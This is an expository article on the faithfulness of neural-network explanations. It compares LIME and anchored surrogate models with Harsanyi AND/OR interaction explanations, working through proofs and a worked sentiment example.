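# Faithfulness Guarantees for Explanations of Neural Networks: Surrogate Models and Interaction-Based Explanations

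## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Reading these parameters doesn't tell a person why the network refused a loan or scored a film review as negative. Researchers have therefore developed methods to explain single outputs, for example by ranking the words that mattered most or by building a simpler model that gives similar answers. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what the network does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as accuracy about the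 model's behavior. An outsider can observe behavior by running the model, but a reasoning process is much harder to identify, so what can be proved about an explanation's faithfulness depends on which definition is used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the network's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions because highlighted punctuation warns them of a wrong answer, but the highlights don't show how the network reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human opinions of an explanation's quality from tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was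 accurate would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) points out that it is easy to construct an explanation that has only one of the two properties, faithfulness or plausibility. A complete copy of the network's parameters is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation that repeats the reasons people give for their own judgment of the same text is perfectly plausible, even though it has no connection with the network.

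An explanation that looks wrong may still be faithful. Suppose it attributes a review's negative score to the words "the" and "a". Either the explanation is unfaithful, or the network really does rely on those words, perhaps because of some accident in its training data. We can't tell which from the explanation alone, because a faithful explanation of a bad network should also look bad. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that because faithfulness concerns the model, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a highly accurate scientific model does not establish that the world works the way the model does.

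### Why anyone wants a proof

Developers use explanations to find the feature that caused a model's error, and if the explanation is unfaithful, they fix the wrong thing. Auditors use explanations to check whether a model relies on race or gender. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put very little attention weight on "he" and "she" while still using gender in their predictions. Many people read attention weights, which are numbers inside the model, as a measure of how much each word counts, and an auditor who did so would have passed those models. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) warn that when software classifies court cases, an unfaithful explanation can make biased reasoning look principled.

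People need an explanation of a decision to contest it, and some laws entitle them to one. Lenders in the United States must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and the official interpretation of the rule requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Shanklin and colleagues report. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out. The Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer group, argues for the right on the grounds that people who cannot learn why a system decided against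 them cannot challenge an error.

Current practice gives little assurance that explanations are faithful. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. By that count, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 23.5% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. That group is small and possibly unrepresentative, though people who answer such a survey are probably more careful than average.

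Many standard tests check conditions that a faithful explanation must meet. They can expose a bad explanation, but Lyu and colleagues stress that passing them doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A proof can establish more than these tests can. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the term "property guarantee" for a demonstration that a method satisfies a precisely defined property under stated assumptions, and they make clear that such a guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is useful.

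### The network as a table of outputs

Proofs about explanations usually treat the trained network as a function that outputs a single number. For a classifier, that number is typically a logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to probabilities) or the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the combined probability of all other classes). A network with many outputs can be treated the same way once someone chooses which output to explain.

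The input consists of n variables that a researcher can keep or mask individually. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) use words or phrases in a prompt, patches in an image and regions in a three-dimensional scan as variables. A masked input is a copy of the input in which a fixed baseline value, such as a padding token, replaces some variables to represent their absence. Each variable is either present or masked, so there are 2^n masked inputs, counting the original. The value function v(S) is the network's output when only the variables in the set S are present.

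Suppose a network that scores the sentiment of short texts receives the phrase "not very good". The phrase has three variables, N for "not", V for "very" and G for "good", so there are eight masked inputs. The scores below are invented log odds of a positive verdict. Zero means the network rates both verdicts as equally likely, and a negative number means it rates a negative verdict as more likely.

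| Variables kept | Masked input | v(S) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | □ □ □ | 0 | 50% |
| N | not □ □ | −1 | 27% |
| V | □ very □ | 0 | 50% |
| G | □ □ good | 3 | 95% |
| N, V | not very □ | −1 | 27% |
| N, G | not □ good | −2 | 12% |
| V, G | □ very good | 4 | 98% |
| N, V, G | not very good | −1 | 27% |

Three families of explanation start from outputs like these. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a surrogate model as a simpler model, such as a decision tree, rule list or sparse linear model, that people train to mimic the network and then interpret in its place. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input.

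An interaction-based explanation splits the network's output into a sum of effects of sets of input variables, such as an effect of "not" and "good" that appears only when both words are present. Zhang and colleagues combine these AND effects with OR effects, which appear when at least one variable in a set is present. They prove that the sum can match the network's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n variables.

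The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, assigns each variable its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the variables can be added. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a version for credit refusals in which the factors in an application switch one by one from the values of an approved reference profile to the applicant's own. Shanklin and colleagues examine this version.

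*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls a sum of interactions a "surrogate logical model", which is fair in the broad sense of a stand-in for the network. The difference is that surrogate methods fit a model by minimizing error on a sample of the network's outputs, whereas interaction methods calculate interactions from the outputs on every masked input.

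### Same outputs, different insides

Two programs can return the same sorted list even if one inserts each item into its place and the other merges shorter lists. Lyu and colleagues use sorting algorithms to show that equal outputs do not imply equal mechanisms. Much of the earlier literature had assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg stated this assumption explicitly but left its validity for others to discuss. The sorting example seems enough to refute it.

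Two networks with quite different parameters could produce the same eight scores in the table. Shapley values and interactions depend only on these scores, so they are identical for both networks. A surrogate is also identical if the sample and the fitting procedure are the same. One therefore cannot tell from explanations of this kind which of the two networks is running.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish behavioral from mechanistic faithfulness in driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. A model is behaviorally faithful if the scene, the text and the path are consistent with one another. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the text causally affect the path. If an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", for example, the path must bend to the right. They prove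 that a mechanistically faithful model passes every consistency check, given a perfect judge of consistency. A model can also pass these checks without being mechanistically faithful, because it can write consistent text but compute its path without using that text.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds that two models can agree in their predictions or in their mechanisms without giving weight to the same parts of the input.

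Nearly all the proven guarantees for surrogate models, interactions and Shapley values concern the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues say that the interactions they study belong to the network as a whole, whereas other work assigns roles to individual neurons or circuits. This focus on outputs is a limitation, but anyone who can run the network can check a claim about its outputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on this kind of check. A statement such as "under this edited input the model chooses this action" is true if the model chooses that action when someone runs it on that input, and false otherwise. Each row of the table is a statement of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar but looser standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

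### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

People who agree to judge explanations by the network's outputs can still disagree about which explanations are faithful. Two tests are common for explanations that pick out a few words as important. Sufficiency measures how much the network's confidence in its original prediction falls when only those words are kept, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much that confidence falls when those words are removed, and a larger fall is better.

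The network gives "not very good" a 73% chance of being negative. Suppose one explanation picks only "not" and another picks "not" and "good". Keeping only "not" leaves the probability at 73%, while keeping "not" and "good" raises it to 88%, so the longer explanation scores better on sufficiency. Deleting "not" leaves "very good" and lowers the probability by 71 points, while deleting both words leaves "very" and lowers it by only 23, so the shorter explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals occur between these tests and a third. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

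Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the definition itself. "Accurate about the model's behavior" doesn't specify what the explanation should assert, which comparison inputs count, or how strictly the assertion must hold. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) settle some of these points by defining an explanation as faithful only relative to a given model, a family of interventions such as masking words, and a tolerance for error. They also require validity, meaning that the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. We can therefore ask of any claimed guarantee which inputs it holds for, with what error, under which assumptions, and with how large an explanation.

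The inputs a guarantee covers matter most, because a guarantee can be exact but cover only a few inputs. An explanation that reproduces all eight scores in the table may still be wrong about "hardly good", or about the same phrase at the end of a long review. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful explanation. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs. They called instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs. Their argument is strong for the whole space of possible inputs, but an explanation can match the model exactly on a finite list.

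Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions agree with the network's outputs, measured on a stated set of inputs. Researchers often report it as R², which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always predicting the average output. Because R² summarizes error over all the inputs, a high value can hide a large error on one of them. For example, an explanation could match seven of the table's eight rows exactly but predict +1 for the full phrase, where the network's output is −1. Its R² over the eight rows would be 0.87, even though it has the wrong sign on the input it was meant to explain. A bound on the worst error would reveal the problem, because it could not be smaller than 2.

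Assumptions can concern the network, for example that its output changes smoothly as more variables appear, or the masked inputs, as in the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. If a network violates a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that network. It therefore matters whether anyone can check the assumptions on the network being explained.

Size is the easiest of the four to overlook. The table shows exactly how the network scores masked copies of "not very good", assuming only that the network returns the same score each time. But the number of rows doubles with every added word. Twenty words give 1,048,576 rows, and a hundred words give about 10^30, which is too many to compute or read.

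## What can a surrogate model guarantee?

The full table of outputs is too large to compute for a long input, so a surrogate method fits a simple formula to a sample of the table's rows. The formula's reliability depends on how closely it matches the network, and on which inputs.

A global surrogate is one simple model that approximates the network on all inputs. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks in 1995, an early example cited in *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025). A tree small enough to read can seldom match a large network on every input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a separate surrogate around each input. They argued that an explanation should at least match the network's behavior near the input it explains, even if it cannot be completely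 faithful.

### How LIME works

LIME makes altered copies of the input by removing random words from a text or graying out random superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels, in an image. It runs the network on each copy and records the output. It then fits a linear model with at most K variables to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The weight is typically exp(−D²/s²), where D is the distance from the original and s is a width set by the user. The user reads each coefficient as the contribution of one word or patch for or against the prediction.

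In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled masked inputs, π(S) is the weight of each masked input, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. In the linear version, the penalty is infinite for any model with more than K variables. An exact search for the best K variables would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

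The procedure is designed to reduce the error, but it does not limit how large the remaining error can be. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a network is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of variables can also make a faithful explanation impossible. For example, a network that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the color of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

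### A linear fit to "not very good"

The phrase "not very good" has only eight masked copies, so we can fit a linear surrogate to all of them, with equal weights and no limit on the number of variables. Least squares gives

g = 0.75 − 3N + 0.5V + 1.5G

where each letter is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. R² is 0.73.

| Masked input | Network | Surrogate | Surrogate minus network |
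|---|---|---|---|
| □ □ □ | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| not □ □ | −1 | −2.25 | −1.25 |
| □ very □ | 0 | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| □ □ good | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| not very □ | −1 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| not □ good | −2 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| □ very good | 4 | 2.75 | −1.25 |
| not very good | −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

For the full phrase, the surrogate predicts −0.25, a 44% chance of a positive verdict, while the network returns −1, a 27% chance. More samples would not help, because the fit already uses every row. The error comes from the linear form, which has to give "good" the same effect in every context. In the network, adding "good" raises the score by 3 alone and by 4 after "very", lowers it by 1 after "not", and leaves it unchanged after "not very". The coefficient of 1.5 is the average of these four effects and equals none of them.

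The result also depends on how the copies are weighted. Suppose each copy keeps each word with probability 0.88, so that copies close to the full phrase get most of the weight. The least-squares surrogate now predicts −0.96 for the full phrase, and R² rises to 0.92. The coefficient of "good" drops from 1.5 to 0.36, much closer to the word's zero effect in the phrase itself. But the new surrogate predicts 2.3 for the fully masked text, where the network returns 0. Both surrogates are correct least-squares fits to the same network, but they average the error over different distributions of inputs. A fidelity score is therefore of little use without the sampling distribution. Even when the distribution is given, the input being explained may have little weight in the score. With equal weights, it is one row in eight here, and would be one in about a million for a text of twenty words.

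Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how much the width of the neighborhood matters. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.06 at the narrowest width they tried, 0.50 at LIME's default width, and 0.81 at the widest. The default width grows with the number of variables, and they argue that it is too large to count as local.

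### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, published the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They studied the version for tables of numbers, which divides each column into quartiles and records only whether a copy's value falls in the same quartile as the original. They assumed that the function to be explained is itself linear, with slope aⱼ for column j, that the samples come from a Gaussian distribution, and that there is no penalty for complexity. Under these assumptions, LIME's coefficients converge, as the number of samples grows, to

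βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples that fall in the original's quartile, and θⱼ depends on the edges of that quartile, the sampling distribution and the width.

Each coefficient is thus proportional to the function's slope, and a column that the function ignores is guaranteed a coefficient of zero. However, the factor of proportionality differs from column to column. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further columns that it ignores. LIME correctly gave those eight coefficients near zero, but it gave the two active columns 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. When they changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second column's coefficient vanished, so the explanation omitted a variable that the function uses.

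They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the original input is generally wrong, however many samples LIME takes. The error persists even though the function is linear, because the surrogate uses the quartile each input value falls in instead of the value itself. They chose the linear case as an easy test and expected the surrogate to do worse on more complicated functions.

Later papers extended the theory. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two researchers, covers the default implementation and confirms that for linear functions LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones. It also finds artifacts that can mislead users when the model divides the input space into boxes, as tree-based models do. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients when the number of samples is large. It also shows that LIME is linear in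 the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that on smooth models each coefficient resembles a sum of integrated gradients over the superpixel. Integrated gradients is another explanation method that accumulates the model's slope along a path from a baseline image to the real one. These results clarify what LIME's coefficients mean, but they don't provide a general bound on how much the surrogate can differ from a deep network.

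### Anchored surrogates

Requiring the surrogate to reproduce the network's output at the explained input removes the error there. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) call this requirement anchoring and combine it with a strict limit of k nonzero weights. In their example, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. An anchored explanation might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history, which add up to exactly 8. Anchoring the equally weighted surrogate for "not very good" changes it to 1.125 − 3.375N + 0.125V + 1.125G. The anchored surrogate predicts −1 for the full phrase, but R² over the eight rows falls from 0.73 to 0.69.

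Koriche and colleagues then separate two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between surrogate and network over a neighborhood of the input. Relevance error looks only at neighbors to which the surrogate gives the same value as the original, and measures how far the network's output for them departs from its output for the original. For a classifier, this is the share of those neighbors that the network puts in a different class. If an explanation of a loan approval names a high income and a low debt ratio, a relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of the applicants who match on both points get a different decision. (An error of zero would make the two conditions a sufficient reason.)

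The running example shows why relevance is useful. All four masked copies that keep "not" have negative scores, so the presence of "not" guarantees a negative score on these inputs. Only two of the four copies that keep "good" have negative scores.

The main theorem links the two errors:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The parameter σ sets how tightly the neighborhood clusters around the original. Each variable has two possible states and independently keeps its original state with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% at σ = 0, 73% at σ = 1 and 88% at σ = 2.

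The proof starts from anchoring, which makes the surrogate equal the network's output at the original input. The surrogate therefore has that same value for every neighbor that counts toward the relevance error, so its error on those neighbors is exactly the departure that relevance measures. These neighbors include every one that keeps all k variables with nonzero weights, so they make up at least a fraction (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the neighborhood. Even if the whole fidelity error fell on them, their average error could not exceed the fidelity error divided by that fraction.

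With five weights, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The proof's only assumption about the network is that its output stays within a fixed range, and few guarantees for deep networks assume so little. The proof also requires the anchor, the limit on weights and this particular neighborhood. Because the variables change independently, a sample can include impossible inputs, such as a person whose age falls in two brackets at once.

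The bound also holds in only one direction. A small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error, but an explanation can have high relevance and poor fidelity if its errors fall on neighbors that differ from the input in the variables it names. Blanc and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for global trees, a result Koriche and colleagues describe as complementary. If a shallow tree rarely disagrees with a classifier, the conditions along a branch give a relevant explanation for most randomly drawn inputs, whereas the anchored bound holds for each individual input.

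Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some of a formula's variables can be set so that most settings of the rest make it true. They encode this problem in a network so that a good explanation exists exactly when the answer is yes. Problems in the class NP^PP combine a search with a count. Here the search is over sets of k variables, and the count is over the exponentially many inputs that match the explained input on those variables. The count alone is already hard to do exactly, although sampling can estimate the relevance error of a given explanation.

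They therefore minimize fidelity error on samples instead, with an exact solver and a faster approximate method. The theoretical sample requirement is very conservative. For five weights, a hundred variables and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 2.9 million samples, whereas the main experiments used 5,000. Even so, the fidelity error changed by at most 0.005 on fresh samples.

### Anchored surrogates against LIME

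Koriche and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of 16 public datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. They explained ten inputs per dataset and limited each explanation to five weights. LIME's surrogate did not match the network's output at the explained input in any of the 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1 on a scale where the classes are −1 and +1, enough to put the surrogate's prediction in the wrong class.

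LIME still had the lower average fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the missing anchor, because without it LIME can fit the explained input less closely to lower its average error. LIME's advantage tended to be larger when its surrogate was further from the network's output at that input, with a correlation of 0.92.

The ranking reversed on relevance. LIME was worse than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was 1.3 times as large at the median, and on a credit-approval dataset it was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the solver. Increasing LIME's samples from 100 to 100,000 did not close the gap on any of the four datasets where this was tested. Unless weights cancel, relevance error depends only on which variables have nonzero weights, so LIME was evidently choosing less informative variables. The comparison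 favors the anchored methods, since they were designed for relevance. Results also varied widely between inputs.

For credit approval, the exact solver's fidelity error was 0.107, so the theorem guarantees a relevance error of at most 0.51. The measured relevance error was 0.007. On the Nomao dataset, the fidelity error was 0.227, which gives a bound of 1.09. This bound guarantees nothing, because the relevance error cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives a useful bound for a five-weight surrogate only if the surrogate fits well or the neighborhood is tight.

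### Tests against transparent models

If a model is simple enough to read, researchers can compare an explanation with the features the model actually uses. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words.

Recovering how much each variable matters is harder. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of separate effects, so every contribution to the output was known. They tested LIME, SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values) and three other explainers on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on real data. SHAP was the most accurate, often by a wide margin. On additive neural networks trained on credit data, its average cosine distance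 from the true contributions (zero means the same direction) was 0.001, against 0.193 for LIME. But all the explainers became less accurate as the models had more variables and more interactions between them. Ordinary neural networks have more interactions than these test models, so Carmichael and Scheirer see no reason to expect the explainers to do better on them.

They also checked whether explainers that predict a model's output well give the right contributions. Across their real datasets, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and contribution accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so good predictions were only weak evidence of a faithful explanation in some cases.

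In a more recent test, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to screen for heart disease, using a large American health survey (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*). Such a model adds up learned curves for single variables and pairs of variables, so the researchers could read off its exact overall importance ranking. They then treated the model as a black box and tried to recover the ranking with LIME and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values through a weighted linear fit.

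KernelSHAP's agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. A τ of 0.87 means that about 94% of pairs of variables were in the right order. LIME's τ stayed near 0.63, or about 81% of pairs, regardless of the number of samples. Its ten most important variables had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true ten, so about six were the same. LIME is designed for single predictions and this was a ranking for the whole population, so some of the shortfall may come from combining many local explanations, although KernelSHAP's explanations were also local and combined, and it did much better.

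These results fit the theory for linear functions, where LIME ignores unused variables but distorts the size of the effects it reports. A LIME explanation is therefore better evidence of which variables a model uses than of how large their effects are.

### When a close copy is a worse predictor

People often use a surrogate to learn why a network performs well, but high fidelity does not justify doing so. Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score as the R² between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. A network that predicts medical insurance costs scored 0.92, so a linear formula reproduced most of its behavior. But the surrogate predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained on the data.

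The network outperformed ordinary regression by only 0.09, so even a small unexplained part of its behavior could account for that entire advantage. This doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than ordinary regression. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits on the same data, they can differ only when the network's errors are correlated with the inputs. The surrogate's 0.67 may therefore reflect flaws in this particular network, which a surrogate would reproduce.

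Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the districts with the lowest and highest incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle-income and the high-income districts. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income districts but better in the high-income ones. The fidelity score did not reflect the network's lower reliability in the high-income districts. This does not make the surrogate unfaithful, since its task is to describe the network, not house prices.

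### Why people still use surrogates

Building a surrogate requires only running the network on chosen inputs, so it works on closed commercial models as well as open ones, and the same code can explain a neural network or a random forest. It can also be fast. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, although a large image network took about ten minutes. The approximate method of Koriche and colleagues took 0.14 seconds on a dataset with 1,652 variables, without guaranteeing that its answer was the best one.

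An explanation can be useful without being exact. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers knew that the classifier relied on snow, so the explanations had led more participants to the correct cue.

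The best argument for surrogates is that anyone can measure their error. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating it on the samples and showing it to the user. Measuring the error at the explained input takes no extra work, because the network's output there is already known. There is little excuse for presenting a LIME explanation without it. For the rest of the neighborhood, fresh samples give a statistical guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, about 4,600 samples are enough to estimate, to within two percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often the surrogate and the network disagree on the class. This number doesn't depend on how many variables there are. The estimate is still only an average over the chosen neighborhood.

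To reduce the surrogate's error, Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's straight line with a model made of connected line segments and drew samples directly from the neighborhood of the input. Their surrogate's error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that also samples locally. However, readers of the new surrogate have a longer formula to read.

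Koriche and colleagues also suggest extending the surrogate with products of variables. A product of N and G would let the surrogate give "good" a different effect after "not". Their bound would still hold, but with a larger exponent, because k products of q variables each can involve up to qk variables. At σ = 1, going from five single variables to five pairs would raise the factor from 4.8 to about 23.

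## What has been proved about interaction-based explanations?

The linear surrogate for "not very good" left an error on every row of the table, which products of variables can remove. Three words allow four products: NV, NG, VG and NVG. A formula with a constant, three single words and four products has eight coefficients, one for each row of the table, and it can match the network exactly:

v = −N + 3G − 4NG + VG

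The other four coefficients are zero. An interaction-based explanation consists of coefficients like these.

### From outputs to interactions

The interaction of a set S of variables is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the order of the interaction. For "not" and "good", the formula gives

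I(NG) = v(NG) − v(N) − v(G) + v(∅) = −2 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −4

Separately, the two words change the score by −1 and +3, which add up to 2. The network returns −2 for the pair, so the interaction is −2 − 2 = −4.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in a 1963 paper on bargaining, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. It measures what a group of players creates together beyond what all its smaller groups create. Here the players are words and the payoff is the network's output.

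Ren, Li and colleagues prove seven properties of these effects in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. One property makes interactions easier to read. When a variable is added to a set, the interaction of the larger set equals the original set's effect when that variable is present minus its effect when the variable is absent. For example, "good" raises the score by 3 on its own and lowers it by 1 after "not", so the interaction of the two words is −4. After "very", "good" raises the score by 4, so the interaction of those two words is +1.

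Another property applies to functions that return a number c when all the variables in one set are present, and 0 otherwise. It guarantees that this set has an interaction of c and that every other interaction is zero. The method also recovers the coefficients of formulas that combine several such terms. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15. If all three variables equal 1 and the baseline values are 0, the interactions are 2 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 1 for x₁ and x₃ together, with a constant of −15.

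### Why the effects always add up

The main theorem, universal matching, is that for every set S of variables kept,

v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all subsets T of S

An interaction contributes only when all its variables are present, so these are exactly the interactions that apply to the masked input. In the running example, four of them are nonzero:

| Masked input | Effects that apply | Sum | Network |
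|---|---|---|---|
| □ □ □ | none | 0 | 0 |
| not □ □ | N −1 | −1 | −1 |
| □ very □ | none | 0 | 0 |
| □ □ good | G +3 | 3 | 3 |
| not very □ | N −1 | −1 | −1 |
| not □ good | N −1, G +3, NG −4 | −2 | −2 |
| □ very good | G +3, VG +1 | 4 | 4 |
| not very good | N −1, G +3, NG −4, VG +1 | −1 | −1 |

The proof takes a few lines. Replace each I(T) in the sum by its definition. The output v(L) of a smaller set L then appears once for every set T that contains L and lies within S, with a plus or minus sign depending on how many variables T adds to L. If S has d more variables than L, there are C(d, m) ways to add m of them, so the total coefficient of v(L) is

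C(d, 0) − C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) − … ± C(d, d) = (1 − 1)^d

This is zero whenever d is at least 1, so the outputs of all the smaller sets cancel, leaving only v(S) with a coefficient of 1. Mathematicians call this argument Möbius inversion.

Ren and colleagues also prove that no other such assignment of effects to sets matches every masked input. They work upward from the smallest sets. When everything is masked, only the constant applies, so it must equal v(∅). When one word is present, only the constant and that word's effect apply, so the output determines the effect. Each larger set adds one equation and one unknown, so its effect is determined too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the result to continuous variables, where the effects are functions instead of single numbers and are again unique under modest assumptions.

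Universal matching therefore holds with zero error on all 2^n masked copies of one input, for one choice of baseline values. It assumes only that the network returns one fixed number for each masked copy. However, the explanation can be very large, because n variables have 2^n interactions, counting the constant, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any of them are small.

### OR interactions

Suppose a review contains the words "boring", "dull" and "awful", and the network's score falls by 2 if at least one of them is present. The interactions defined so far are AND effects, and it takes many of them to describe this rule. Each word alone has an effect of −2. Two words together still lower the score by only 2, so each pair has a correcting effect of +2. For all three words, the single-word and pair effects sum to zero, so the triple has an effect of −2. The rule therefore takes seven AND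 effects for three words, and 2^k − 1 for k words.

A single OR effect of −2 for the three words describes the whole rule. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give a formula for explaining a network with OR effects alone. If U is the set of all variables, the OR effect of a nonempty set S is

J(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(U without T)

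where T again runs over the subsets of S, and the constant is v(∅). These are the only OR effects that match every masked input. The result for AND effects carries over because "at least one word is present" is the opposite of "all the words are absent". As *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* shows, swapping the roles of the original values and the baseline values turns each OR effect into an AND effect with the opposite sign.

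For "not very good", the OR formula gives −5 for "not", +1 for "very", +4 for "not" or "good", and −1 for "very" or "good". These four effects also reproduce all eight outputs. The OR effect of "not" is −5, while its AND effect was −1, because the two effects measure different changes. A single word's AND effect is the change in score from adding it to a fully masked text, and its OR effect is the change from restoring it to an otherwise complete text. Adding "not" to a blank text lowers the score from 0 to −1, while restoring it to "very good" lowers the score from 4 to −1.

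### Splitting the output between AND and OR

Real networks probably respond to both kinds of pattern, so researchers split each output into a part for AND effects and a part for OR effects. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves that universal matching holds for any such split. The AND effects and the OR effects each match their own part exactly, so together they match the network's full output.

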